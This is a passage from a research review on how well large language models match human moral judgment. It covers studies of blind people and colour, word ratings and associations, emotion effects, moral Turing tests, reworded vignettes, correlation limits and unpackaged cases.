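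People born blind learn about colour almost entirely from what others tell them, so studying them tests how much words can teach without one kind of experience. Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny (2019) asked 20 people born blind and two groups of sighted people to sort and compare animals by their appearance. Blind and sighted participants agreed substantially about size, shape and the texture of skin, but much less about colour.

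This is surprising because sighted people found colour the easiest of these features to put into words. If blind people were remembering what sighted people said, they should have done best on colour. Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from other facts, such as what kind of animal it is and where it lives. Someone who knows that a bat is a mammal can infer that it probably has fur, but nothing about how an elephant lives suggests that it is grey.

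In a second study (2021), Kim and colleagues found that blind people are less likely than sighted people to say that bananas are yellow, but understand quite well how colour works. Both groups expect two bananas or two stop signs to be the same colour, but not two cars. They also make similar guesses about objects they have never heard of and give similar explanations for them. So language seems to convey how colour works better than it conveys the colours of particular objects.

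Something similar might be true of morality. A learner with no feelings could understand that insults hurt more in public, or that an apology loses its value if someone demands it, because these facts connect with much else that people write. It would have more trouble with facts that can't be inferred from the rest, such as exactly how much a particular remark stings. The comparison is limited because blind people have other senses, emotions and a lifetime of dealing with people, and their knowledge of colour has little to do with whether they treat anyone well.

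### Rating words for sight, touch and movement

LLMs lack far more experience than any blind person does. In *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate 4,442 words as people had in earlier surveys. The questions included how pleasant a word's meaning was, how easy it was to picture, and how much people experienced it through each sense or by moving parts of the body.

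GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both matched people well on how good or bad a word's meaning was, with correlations above 0.9. GPT-4's median correlation with people was 0.77 on emotion and other dimensions that don't directly involve the senses or movement, but 0.57 on those that do. GPT-3.5 did worse on both, at 0.64 and 0.35. The version that Xu and colleagues published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025 reached the same overall conclusion that models without grounding recover the non-sensory features of human concepts but not the sensory and motor ones.

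This is fairly encouraging for moral competence, since how pleasant or unpleasant people find "betrayal" probably matters more than how much they experience it through their feet. Xu and colleagues also found that GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on dimensions related to vision, and suggested that training on images caused this. But the two models also differed in other ways, and OpenAI had disclosed little about them.

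Newer results suggest that larger size and better training on text can supply much of what images were supposed to supply. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) had 21 models rate 751 nouns on 14 dimensions. On the sensory dimensions, the correlation between the text-only Llama 3.1's ratings and people's rose from −0.16 at 8 billion parameters to 0.73 at 70 billion. A text-only Qwen model with 8 billion parameters reached 0.81, while a related model also trained on images reached 0.30. The best models now reach almost 0.9 on these dimensions, so the sensory half of Xu and colleagues' conclusion is out of date, at least for ratings.

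Language models are still weak on movement. Several leading models scored below 0.2 on how strongly people relate a word to their own movement, and larger models weren't reliably better.

### What "justice" brings to mind

In their main experiment, Chlapanis and colleagues asked each model for associations rather than ratings. They gave it 293 abstract nouns and asked it to list four associations, situations or properties for each, as spontaneously as possible. The instructions gave "sympathy" as an example, with the answers "hug, friends, joy, sun". The researchers sorted the models' answers into sensory and motor features (hug), social situations (friends), internal states and emotions (joy) and verbal associations (sun), and compared the results with an earlier study of people.

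| | Internal states and emotions | Verbal associations | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 32.5% | 26.0% | about 0.97 (estimated) |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.5% | 44.7% | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.5% | 48.1% | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.6% | 47.9% | 0.26 |

People mentioned feelings and other internal states more than twice as often as these three models did. The correlations in the last column measure whether the same words prompt the same kinds of answer in people and models. If people mention feelings much more often for "guilt" than for "theory", a humanlike model should do the same. No model's correlation with people exceeded about 0.38, whereas two groups of people would correlate at an estimated 0.97. The models resembled each other much more than they resembled people, and larger models did no better.

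A second experiment, with 235 abstract words and a different way of sorting the answers, gave nearly the same result. The best score was 0.37, compared with 0.92 for people.

Chlapanis and colleagues tried several ways to close the gap. Asking for eight or twelve properties instead of four helped only a little, so the models weren't omitting feelings simply for lack of space. Asking them to answer like an ordinary person raised the score of the best of the three leading models to 0.34. Asking them to recall moments when they had personally experienced the thing made all three worse, perhaps because they had no such moments to recall.

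Training on images didn't help either. In two pairs of similar Qwen models, the model that could also handle images was less humanlike than the one that couldn't, slightly in one pair and clearly in the other. The models in each pair may differ in other ways, so this is only weak evidence.

Post-training may be partly responsible. Developers usually train chatbots to be informative and somewhat impersonal, and a chatbot trained this way might well answer "court" where a person would answer "anger". Two models with only pretraining scored 0.41 and 0.45, while their post-trained versions scored 0.37 and 0.36 in the same format. The pretrained models' answers also mentioned internal states more often. But these models needed extra examples in the prompt to do the task, and the examples could have influenced their answers.

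There are also reasons to think the true gap is smaller than the measured one, 0.38 against 0.97. In the first experiment, the people responded to German words, while the models responded to English translations. Different coders sorted the people's answers and the models' answers, and two human coders agreed on only 69% of the models' answers. Chlapanis and colleagues found that replacing their automatic coder with human coders barely changed the scores, but these human coders hadn't sorted the people's answers. The second experiment used English throughout, so translation can't explain the whole gap.

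The second experiment also included ordinary concrete words, on which the models scored between 0.36 and 0.53 and people scored 0.92. Chlapanis and colleagues emphasise that models do better on these words than on abstract ones. But the models still score far below people on concrete words, so much of the gap has nothing to do with abstract ideas like justice.

### Why a word association isn't a judgment

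The models came much closer to the human level when they rated words directly. The best model reached 0.76 across the 14 dimensions, which included emotion and morality, compared with about 0.87 for people. On the 93 words used in both experiments, the models averaged 78% of the human level when rating and 32% when listing properties. They could rate "guilt" as strongly related to emotion, but were less likely to mention an emotion when listing properties.

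Rating tests whether a model can apply a dimension the experimenter has named, while listing properties tests which of the many things it could say about a word come out first. The difference is like that between a student who can explain why patients play down their pain and one who thinks of it at the bedside, so the result is mildly worrying for anyone who wants models to notice moral considerations without help.

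Free association is a poor guide to moral judgment. A fair-minded judge might respond to "justice" with "court, law, scales, verdict", and a con man might respond to "trust" with "warmth, comfort, fear, hurt". When a model judges a real case, the details of the case influence its answer far more than the first four words it would list for "justice". The rankings also support this, since Qwen3 8B, a small model, scored 0.37 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.26, yet the small model is very unlikely to be the better moral judge.

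Nobody seems to have tested the connection directly. Researchers could check whether models with more humanlike associations also agree more with people about moral cases, after controlling for model size. They could also change the associations and see whether the judgments change. Chlapanis and colleagues found a feature inside a small model that tracked internal states, and turning it up made the model list more feelings. Researchers could test the same model on moral dilemmas with the feature turned up and down.

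### Buying a puppy with joy or remorse

Models do respond to feelings that a text mentions. Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, took 4,678 contested situations from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. In one, the narrator buys a purebred puppy from a breeder instead of adopting from a shelter. Saim and Jiang wrote one version where the narrator does this "feeling joy" and another "feeling remorse", and asked seven models to rate each from 1 (clearly wrong) to 7 (entirely acceptable).

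Positive emotions usually made the models' judgments more lenient, and negative ones usually made them harsher. Qwen-3-8B was the most sensitive, with average shifts of +1.21 points for positive emotions and −1.15 for negative ones, compared with +0.12 and −0.24 for GPT-5.1. Some emotions had the opposite effect. Remorse, though negative, made judgments more lenient, and relief, though positive, could make them harsher, perhaps because it suggests that the narrator expected to get into trouble.

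Saim and Jiang also used groups of claims that differ in a few words. For example, it is reasonable to expect your boyfriend to take you to dinner because it's your anniversary, but not because you cheated on him. Adding a negative emotion led Llama-3.1-8B to rate the unreasonable claims above the reasonable ones in 20% of groups, compared with 3% or 4% for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash.

Four people rated 100 of the Reddit situations for comparison. On average they became slightly more lenient, by 0.20 points with positive emotions and 0.25 with negative ones. Saim and Jiang conclude that people don't show the models' systematic shifts, but four raters are too few to establish this, especially since one showed the same pattern as most of the models and the others varied a lot.

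In the study, the narrator has the feeling and the model only reads about it, so the results are not evidence that models have moods. In the disgust experiments, by contrast, the judge felt something unrelated to the case. A narrator's feelings can also be relevant, since someone who feels remorse about a selfish act has at least noticed that it was selfish, and a good judge would take that into account.

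The general tendency to approve of whatever people do happily is harder to defend. A likely cause is that writers mention anger, fear and disgust more often when something has gone wrong, so a model that has learned this connection may treat an unhappy narrator as a guilty one. The larger models mostly avoided the mistake, so text apparently contains enough information to correct it.

### Moral expertise without feelings

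Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu (2025), in *Crocodile Tears*, a paper from Harvard's Allen Lab for Democracy Renovation, propose that we judge AI systems by a form of moral intelligence that doesn't rely on feelings. It consists of expertise (knowing about moral issues and arguing credibly for an answer), sensitivity (detecting that a moral issue is present), coherence between stated beliefs and choices, and transparency about values. They think human moral intelligence also includes qualities such as kindness and forgiveness, which they consider inappropriate to expect from a system with no affective processes.

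Hubbard and colleagues tested how four models from 2024 and 2025 respond to three kinds of choice, running each model 15 times. Some choices set a moral value against money, such as worker safety against profit. Others set two moral values against each other, such as worker safety against reducing pollution, and others involved no moral value. People find choices between two moral values the hardest and split roughly evenly between the options. The models also rated these choices as much harder than those between a moral value and money, yet they picked the same option, such as worker safety, in 52 of 60 runs. Hubbard and colleagues compare this to crocodile tears, because the models appear to agonise over a decision they almost always make the same way.

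That seems too harsh. Running one model 15 times is more like asking one person 15 times than asking 15 people, and a person who finds a choice painful may still make it the same way every time. In the choices without moral values, the models also picked the first option 26 times and the second only three times, so a bias toward the first option may explain part of the agreement. But the results do illustrate how little we can learn from a model's report of difficulty. When a person says a decision was agonising, we assume the feeling made her think longer or look for a compromise. A model may produce the same sentence because people usually write it about such decisions.

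Some philosophers think that accounts like the one from Hubbard and colleagues leave out moral judgment itself. Jesse Prinz argues in *The Emotional Construction of Morals* (2007) that to judge an act wrong is to have a sentiment of disapproval towards it. On this view, a psychopath who says that stealing is wrong is only reporting what other people think, and so is an LLM. Joshua May, who worked with Haas and colleagues on their roadmap for testing moral competence, argues nearly the opposite in *Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind* (2018). He holds that moral judgment depends mainly on reasoning, much of it unconscious, and that there is only weak evidence that emotion is essential to it.

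Part of this dispute is about the word "judgment". If judging something wrong means disapproving of it with feeling, a system without feelings can't do it, but that definition doesn't settle whether the system's answers will be good. Haas and colleagues' definition of competence requires a system to respond to the considerations that matter, and leaves open whether it must feel anything to do so. The evidence from psychopaths and brain damage fits May's view somewhat better than Prinz's, since people with very little guilt or empathy get most cases right. It is also compatible with a weaker claim, that feelings help people judge hard cases and notice when a situation raises a moral question.

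Even if May is right, an LLM's judgments may still depend on feelings that other people had. Blind people can learn about colour only because sighted people talk about it. Similarly, LLMs learn from writers whose hurt, shame or outrage influenced what they wrote. This may work well for familiar wrongs but less well for new ones, such as a new way of humiliating people online, because there would be no written reactions to learn from. A person can imagine being the victim and notice that she hates the idea. A model would have to reason from similar cases, which might work just as well, but it would have no reaction of its own to help it notice a bad comparison.

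## How closely do language models match people on written moral cases?

Researchers typically measure what an LLM has picked up from people's reactions by giving it and a group of people the same written cases and comparing their verdicts. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 and criticized the field for mainly asking whether models match human judgments on carefully chosen scenarios.

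### A correlation of 0.95

The best-known match is an early one from 2023, when the psychologist Danica Dillion and her colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate 464 short scenarios that people had already rated in other researchers' studies. The scenarios ranged from yelling at a waiter to seriously hurting someone. The model's ratings correlated with people's average ratings at 0.95, where 1 would mean that the two sets rise and fall together perfectly.

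GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, and some of these scenarios may have been in its training data, but memorised answers probably explain only a little of the match. In *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) rewrote 72 old scenarios, changing how much help or harm someone caused, whether they meant to, or how vulnerable the other person was. Then 727 Americans and four models rated the old and new versions. The models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or 0.98 on the old scenarios and between 0.89 and 0.95 on the new ones.

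### Preferred, mistaken for human, or right

A 2025 study by Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-4o's moral advice with that of The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. American raters found GPT-4o's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy and correct.

In 1950, Alan Turing proposed judging a machine by whether people could tell its conversation from a person's. In 2000, Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser adapted this into a moral Turing test, which a machine passes if people can't tell its moral judgments from a human's. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, showed 299 American adults moral evaluations by people and by GPT-4 without saying which was which. The participants thought GPT-4's evaluations were more intelligent and trustworthy than the human ones. But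 they could often tell which ones GPT-4 had written, partly because those showed less emotion, so GPT-4 failed the test.

The model was compared with a weak human baseline, since the human answers came from undergraduates, and there were only ten pairs of answers. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a reply, attributes the preference for the model's answers to their style.

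In a series of similar experiments reported in *A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026), participants guessed better than chance whether a person or a model had written a justification, but were right less than 75% of the time. They didn't prefer the human justifications overall, and they favoured the models' in especially difficult moral cases. They also agreed less with a judgment when they believed a machine had made it, whether or not one had. The machine answers came from versions of GPT-3.5, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

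Length, typos, first-person pronouns and words like "save" and "lives" all influenced people's guesses, so a developer could make a model harder to detect by adding a few typos, without improving its ethics. Being preferred is different from passing as human, and neither makes an answer right. People who write to an advice column may prefer to hear that they did nothing wrong, and a machine trained on the opinions of Virginia gentlemen in 1800 might have passed for one of them and won their approval while defending slavery.

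A model's agreement with people is still decent evidence that it is right about cases where nearly everyone has good reason to agree, such as leaving children in a hot car. But a model can agree for bad reasons. One way to detect this is to change the facts that make the act right or wrong and keep nearly everything else in the case the same.

### The briefcase and its key

*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) changed a few words, sometimes only one letter, in 30 of the scenarios from the 2023 study, so that each sentence looked much the same but meant something different. A model's rating should change with the meaning if the model responds to what an act involves, and stay the same if it responds to familiar wording.

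They recruited Americans online, and 374 passed the attention check. Each rated either the original or the reworded items from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both sets, ten times each, after seeing some example ratings. Here are two of the pairs:

| What the person did | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Found an expensive briefcase and tried to locate its owner | 3.36 | 3.64 |
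| Found an expensive briefcase and tried to locate its key | −0.47 | 3.74 |
| Campaigned to release wrongfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 | 3.86 |
| Campaigned to release rightfully convicted prisoners | −1.35 | 3.81 |

People's approval dropped by almost four points when the man looked for the key, which probably meant he wanted to see what was inside. GPT-4o-mini rated him slightly higher than the man who looked for the owner.

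Across all 30 pairs, people's average ratings moved by 2.20 points and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42. The correlation between GPT-4o-mini's ratings and people's was 0.99 on the original items and 0.53 on the reworded ones. The correlation fell from 0.97 to 0.46 for GPT-3.5, and from 0.99 to 0.64 for Llama 3.1, an open model with 70 billion parameters.

GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the reworded items correlated with people's ratings at 0.53. A model that ignored the rewording and repeated people's ratings of the original items would have done as well, because people's ratings of the two versions correlated at 0.54. The 0.53 is therefore not a partial success. Llama did slightly better than this baseline.

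The fourth model was Centaur, a version of Llama that other researchers trained further on about 10 million human responses from 160 psychology experiments. It reached 0.61 on the reworded items, so the extra training didn't help here. However, Delphi, a model trained specifically on people's moral verdicts, has outperformed GPT-4 at moral judgment.

Schröder and colleagues conclude that LLMs generalise by similarity of wording rather than of meaning. Four models are limited evidence for such a broad conclusion, especially since two share the same foundation and none was among the best available in 2025. The drop also varied, with correlations on the reworded items ranging from 0.46 for GPT-3.5 to 0.64 for Llama, so other models might do better still.

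### Were the new sentences too strange?

Some of the rewordings are so odd that a sensible reader might take them for mistakes. In one, a person closes the elevator door before "an elderly mosquito" can get in, and in another someone rescues a tree from an injured kitten. A third replaces "shame" with "shave". Chatbots see typos all the time, and it is usually helpful for them to work out what the writer meant and silently correct the error.

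Schröder and colleagues warned both people and models that the text might contain surprising words and that "These are not errors." A model that corrected the sentences anyway was not following its instructions, but some people probably did the same. On average, people gave 1.76 to someone who "helped a man in a wheelchair into a busy intersection", a surprisingly favorable score for an act that could kill the man. Presumably many of them read "into" as "across".

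Dillion and colleagues asked people how confusing each scenario was. The average was 2.70 for the reworded items from Schröder and colleagues, 1.45 for the originals and 1.58 for the scenarios Dillion and colleagues had rewritten themselves. The models' ratings were 1.08 points further from people's on the reworded items. Adjusting for confusion reduced this difference to 0.63, and also adjusting for how much people disagreed with each other reduced it to 0.44, which was no longer statistically significant.

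This shows that strange wording explains a good part of the gap, but it may not explain all of it. The case about looking for the key to a briefcase, for example, is not strange. With only 30 pairs, the remaining gap could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.21 and 1.08 points. People also disagree about some cases because the cases are hard, so adjusting for disagreement may hide places where the models judge badly, as Dillion and colleagues acknowledge.

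GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini scored about 0.5 on one set of new scenarios and at least 0.89 on the other, so the choice of scenarios matters a great deal. Dillion and colleagues changed the wording of their scenarios as well as the meaning, which probably made the new meaning easier to detect than in Schröder and colleagues' scenarios, which kept nearly all the familiar words. Schröder and colleagues' scenarios resemble trick questions, but a moral adviser will meet some cases like them, because the one unusual detail in a familiar story should often decide the case.

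### What a high correlation hides

A correlation ignores how high the ratings are and how far apart. Suppose people and two imaginary models rate four acts on the same scale:

| Act | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a partner's messages | −3 | −1 | −1.5 |
| Skipping a friend's party | −1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Lending a neighbour a ladder | 1 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Returning a lost wallet | 2 | 4 | 1 |

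Both models' ratings have a correlation of exactly 1 with people's ratings. However, Model A's ratings are all two points higher than people's, so it rates skipping the party as good, while Model B's are all half the size, so it rates snooping as a minor fault. The correlation also doesn't measure how much people agree with each other. Their average of −1 for skipping the party could mean that everyone finds it slightly bad, or that many find it terrible and others see nothing wrong with it.

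A high correlation is also easy to get when the acts are all clearly good or clearly bad. In the original 30 items that Schröder and colleagues used, every average human rating was either below −1.9 or at least 2.4. A judge who gave every good act one score and every bad act another would correlate with people at 0.99 on these items, as high as GPT-4o-mini did. The full set of 464 scenarios included milder acts, so the correlation of 0.95 was probably harder to reach there, but some of it must still come from separating good acts from bad ones.

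Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes how a team led by Matthew Grizzard compared two OpenAI models, including GPT-4o, with 940 people on 60 situations. The models' ratings correlated highly with people's but clearly differed from them in 52 of the 60. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse.

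Dillion and colleagues partly defend the models. When they split their human participants into two random halves, the halves' ratings of each scenario also differed, by 0.23 points on average, so some difference from people's averages is unavoidable. They found that three of their four models, including GPT-5, didn't rate acts consistently higher or lower than people. However, a model that exaggerates in both directions would get the same result, because its excessive praise and blame cancel out.

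A single number isn't enough to describe how closely a model matches people's moral judgments. In the paper's results, GPT-5's correlation with people was 0.97, as high as any model's, but its average squared error was 1.00, compared with 0.57 for Qwen-3-32B, a much smaller model. Correlation is more useful for predicting which of two acts people will think worse, while error is more useful for predicting whether they will condemn an act at all.

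### How much do people disagree?

Averages also don't show how much people disagree. In the study by Schröder and colleagues, people's ratings of a single item typically had a standard deviation of one to two and a half points, while GPT-4o-mini's ten answers were usually within a few tenths of a point of each other. Some researchers treat a model's repeated answers as if they came from a group of people, but in this study those answers varied much less than people's ratings did.

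But a model can estimate how much people disagree even when its own answers don't reflect that disagreement. Dillion and colleagues asked models what share of people would choose each rating, or how widely the ratings would spread. For most models, this gave a much better picture of human opinion than asking for the model's own rating 500 times. GPT-5's estimates of the spread correlated with the true spread at 0.53. Its stated confidence in its own rating was also lower when people disagreed more, but didn't predict how far that rating was from people's average.

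Models do less well outside short American scenarios. Dillion and colleagues used an international survey of family values in 32 countries, published after the training cutoffs of the two models they tested. GPT-4.1's estimates of each country's average answers correlated with the real averages at 0.60. Its errors were smallest for the United States and largest for Japan. The questions may explain the drop from 0.97 to 0.60 as much as the countries do, since opinions on family life don't divide neatly into good and bad.

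When the researchers gave Llama 3.3 a person's age, sex, country, religion and education and asked it to answer as that person, its answers had a correlation of only 0.28 with the person's own. Averaging makes prediction much easier, so a model can predict Americans' average answers well and still predict a particular American's answers poorly.

### One kidney, two patients

Deciding who gets a scarce organ requires weighing several considerations against each other. *Who gets the kidney?* (Fetzer, 2026) describes a study in which Hadi Hosseini and colleagues at Penn State asked several chatbots to choose between pairs of imaginary patients who needed the same kidney. The patients differed in traits such as age, health, drinking habits and number of dependents. Hundreds of people with no specified medical training had faced the same choices in earlier studies.

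The models often gave the traits different weights than people did. They tended to focus on one factor, such as drinking, where people balanced several. Some versions of the task also allowed a coin flip. People were often indecisive, but the models almost always chose a patient.

Hosseini suggests that people may choose the coin to avoid responsibility, in which case the models' decisiveness isn't obviously a fault. But a coin is also a fair way to choose between two people with equal claims. A doctor who always decides close calls against drinkers does limited harm, because other doctors may decide them differently. If many hospitals relied on the same model, the same kind of patient would lose the close calls at all of them.

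The difference in priorities is evidence against a simple reading of the 0.95 correlation. In most of the rating studies, one feature of each short scenario determines the answer, so a model only needs to identify that feature. In the kidney cases, every feature matters, and the answer depends on how much weight each one gets. A model could know everything people consider relevant and still weigh it differently than they do.

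### What chatbots think is reasonable

Legal standards often depend on what a reasonable person would do, and so on ordinary people's sense of how much is too much. Duke Today's *Can AI Judge What's "Reasonable"?* (2026) summarises a study in which the law professor Christopher Buccafusco and the computer scientists Emily Wenger and Nirav Patel asked people and chatbots about 25 situations, such as how much notice a landlord should give before entering a flat, or how late a building project may run.

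The models' answers were generally similar to people's but varied less, and the models sometimes treated reasonableness as a fixed rule. They agreed most with older, white, male and college-educated participants, and often gave companies and government agencies more leeway than they gave individuals.

The last result might come from reporting bias. Companies and agencies publish a great deal about why their deadlines slip and their rules are necessary, while most tenants who put up with an unannounced visit write nothing about it. Post-training could also make a model deferential to institutions, and the study's results are consistent with either explanation.

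### Does thinking longer help?

People may change their answer to a hard moral question after thinking it over, so testing a model only on instant answers may underestimate what it can do. Madur gave five recent models 100 scenarios with their reasoning mode off or at its lowest setting, and again with more reasoning. The extra reasoning changed Claude Sonnet 4.6's and Gemini 3 Flash's verdicts in 1% of scenarios, GPT-5.5's in 6%, DeepSeek-V3.1's in 8% and Qwen3.5's in 9%.

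The amount of reasoning varied widely. Claude used 33 tokens on average, or a sentence or two, while Qwen used 2,639. Claude's reasoning was probably too short to change many verdicts, but Gemini used over 500 tokens and hardly changed its verdicts either.

Without extra reasoning, all five models agreed on 79 of the 100 scenarios. On the other 21, they agreed about as much as chance would predict. With reasoning, the average number of agreeing pairs of models on those 21 scenarios rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10. This rise may not be progress, because Madur picked the 21 for the models' initial disagreement, and any change was likely to bring some of the models closer. Agreement over all 100 scenarios barely changed, so new disagreements among the other 79 must have offset most of the gain.

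Reasoning may have helped more with consistency. Madur also varied details such as a person's race, religion or occupation in ten of the scenarios. DeepSeek's verdict depended on them in three of the ten when it answered instantly and in one when it reasoned. These numbers are too small to prove much, but such an improvement would matter even if it brought the model no closer to people, whose judgments can also be prejudiced.

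Madur collected no human verdicts, so the study can't show whether reasoning brings models closer to people. Five models could converge on an answer that most people reject.

### What a match says about text

When a model matches people's average verdicts on new scenarios, its training very probably contained the information needed to produce those verdicts, and most of that training was text. The match is therefore good evidence that ordinary opinion about clearly described acts is not the part of moral competence missing from text. It is much weaker evidence about other parts, partly because the scenarios contain little besides the details that matter, which people in real situations have to find for themselves.

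A mismatch between a model and people is weaker evidence about what text contains. GPT-4o-mini's failure with the briefcase can't plausibly be due to missing text, since many stories include thieves, keys and other people's luggage. A small model may have made poor use of the text it was trained on.

Post-training is another possible cause. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) used a new collection of psychological data to compare models before and after developers turned them into assistants. Post-training consistently made models less like people, across different families and sizes. The difference was larger in newer generations, even though models with only pretraining kept getting more humanlike. Moral judgment is only part of human behaviour, but if the result holds there, some mismatches appear because developers trained models away from what they had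 learned from text. Developers may sometimes have been right to do this, because people's judgments include plenty of mistakes.

Differences between models also suggest that gaps in written text are a poor explanation for their mismatch with people. *Experimenting on the psychology of LLMs* (Roth, 2026) quotes a summary of a study by Christoph Engel, Yoan Hermstrüwer and Alison Kim, which compared models with people on trolley problems and similar dilemmas. GPT-4 was "outright utilitarian" and essentially ignored an instruction to decide on other grounds, while o3-mini, a later OpenAI model, followed it. Among four models from other companies, Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest to people, and Llama 4 Scout and Mistral Nemo leaned strongly towards saving the greater number. The developers used different mixtures of text but drew on much the same public writing. A gap in that writing should therefore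 have affected all these models, but Claude largely avoided the mismatch.

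## What happens when nobody points out what matters in a situation?

Models agree with people most closely about cases that somebody has written up for them, which researchers call vignettes. Whoever writes a vignette has already decided what the reader needs to know about the situation.

### One patient, two descriptions

Kilov and colleagues list five ways in which vignette writers do some of the reader's moral reasoning in advance. The writers keep only details whose moral importance is unmistakable. They choose words that already carry a judgment, such as "steal", "lie" or "save". They frame the story as a dilemma, typically ending with a question that forces a choice. They cut details that might catch the eye but don't matter, such as the weather or the furniture. And they rely on the ordinary assumption that people mention things for a reason, so readers take whatever remains to be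 relevant.

With all five, the hospital patient might come out like this:

> Ruth, 81, is in severe pain after an operation but refuses medication because she doesn't want to be a burden. Should her nurse respect her refusal or urge her to accept relief?

The vignette gives away both her pain and her reason for hiding it, which the nurse had to find out. Now imagine that an observer sat on the ward that evening and tried to write down everything:

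> At 18:40, bed 2 wants the window shut. Pharmacy rings about bed 6's blood thinner. Bed 4 has a pulse of 104, a blood pressure of 152/88 and a normal temperature. A porter is looking for a wheelchair. At 18:50, the supper trays go back. Bed 4 has eaten her bread but not the pudding, which is at the far end of the table. Bed 5's son asks where to pay for parking. A nurse offers bed 4 something for pain. Bed 4 says, "Don't trouble yourself," and looks towards the corridor. Bed 1's drip alarm goes off. At 18:55, bed 4 is on her back, as she was at 16:00. Bed 3 wants the football on.

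A reader who knows what to look for can see from the record that the patient in bed 4 has a fast pulse, seems not to have moved for nearly three hours and has left the food she would have had to reach for. But the record doesn't end with a question, and nothing in it marks bed 4 as needing more thought than bed 6.

Research on models relies almost entirely on cases like the vignette. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers in *Beyond Verdicts* and found that 66 used fixed sets of cases, ranging from eight cases to over 97,000. By their count, only one paper, a 2021 study by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues that used text adventure games, gave models a raw stream of information and left them to find the morally relevant details. Snoswell and colleagues compare packaging a case, with those details already picked out, to doing 99% of the work for the model and then testing it on the last 1%.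 The number is rhetorical, but members of the same group have also tried to measure how much packaging matters.

### Twelve published cases and twelve new ones

For their first experiment, Kilov and colleagues took 12 vignettes from published research, including the story of Heinz, who can't afford the drug that would save his wife. Six models and 22 members of the public answered the same five questions about them, one for each skill in the table below. Then 590 assessors, recruited online, compared pairs of answers and picked the better one on each skill.

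The second experiment used 12 new cases, based on an unpublished collection of stories so that they couldn't have been in the models' training data. The researchers removed morally loaded words and added irrelevant details. In one case, Ethan visits a home on behalf of a cat rescue. It has rained recently, a train goes by and dogs are barking. The family's three children are thin, wear threadbare clothes and try to hug him, and boxes and bags cover the floors. Ethan reports that the home isn't suitable for a cat, and his boss tells him not to tell anyone else what he saw. The story never mentions neglect or poverty, so readers have to notice for themselves that the children may matter more than the cat. Professional moral philosophers also answered this time, and 586 assessors compared the answers.

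Kilov and colleagues turned the comparisons into scores similar to chess ratings, with the public's answers at zero. A score of +0.33 means that assessors would prefer the model's answer to the public's about 58% of the time, and a score of −0.35 means they would prefer it about 41% of the time. The table lists only the models whose scores differed from the public's by more than chance would easily explain.

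| Skill | Published cases | New cases |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying relevant features | GPT-4o +0.33, o1 +0.24, DeepSeek V3 +0.17, Claude 3.7 Sonnet +0.14 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet −0.35, Gemini 1.5 Flash −0.21, DeepSeek V3 −0.14 |
| Weighting them | GPT-4o +0.28, o1 +0.25, Claude 3.7 Sonnet +0.18 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet −0.34, Gemini 1.5 Flash −0.17 |
| Giving reasons | GPT-4o +0.18 | None |
| Reaching a conclusion | Llama 3.3 +0.20 | None |
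| Spotting missing information | DeepSeek V3 +0.22, Llama 3.3 +0.20, GPT-4o +0.17, Gemini 1.5 Flash +0.16 | Gemini 1.5 Flash did better |

No model did worse than the public at anything on the published cases, but three of the six did worse at identifying what mattered in the new ones. The other three, GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.3, didn't clearly differ from the public, although GPT-4o and o1 had done better than the public on the published cases. All six gave reasons and reached conclusions about as well as people did, so the difficulty seems to be mainly in picking out and weighting the relevant features.

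### How far to trust the reversal

Each experiment compares the models with only 12 human answers. Kilov and colleagues had four to six answers from the public for each published vignette and kept the best one, judging partly by how extensive and persuasive its moral justifications were. They chose human answers to the new cases in much the same way, but used each model's first answer. Falling slightly behind the best of about five people is not a poor result, and beating that person on the published cases was more impressive than it sounds. Having hundreds of assessors doesn't help much with the small number of human answers, because they all read the same ones. If the second group of volunteers happened to include some perceptive writers, every model would appear to have got worse.

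Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that style may also have swayed the assessors. Style can't easily explain the reversal, since the models presumably wrote in much the same way both times, but the two groups of assessors may have had different tastes. Most of the first group lived in the United States or Canada, and most of the second in Britain. DeepSeek's −0.14 could also be due to chance, since one or two of the 30 comparisons between models and the public on the new cases should look significant by chance, but this is a much less plausible explanation for Claude's −0.35.

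The philosophers did no better than the public on any of the five skills. Perhaps training in ethics doesn't make people more perceptive, which would be consistent with Ryle's view. Or perhaps the assessors couldn't recognise more perceptive answers, in which case we should also be less confident that Claude's answers were worse.

The new cases are still vignettes, with some added detail. Eleven of the 12 end with a question about what someone should do, and the instructions told the models to expect questions about the moral aspects of a story. A model that did well would have shown that it can find what matters when told to look, which is easier than noticing it unprompted.

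The new cases were also unfamiliar as well as cluttered, so the models may have done worse on them simply because they had seen published dilemmas like Heinz's many times before. Separating the two explanations would require giving a model the same case with and without the clutter.

### The same case with added noise

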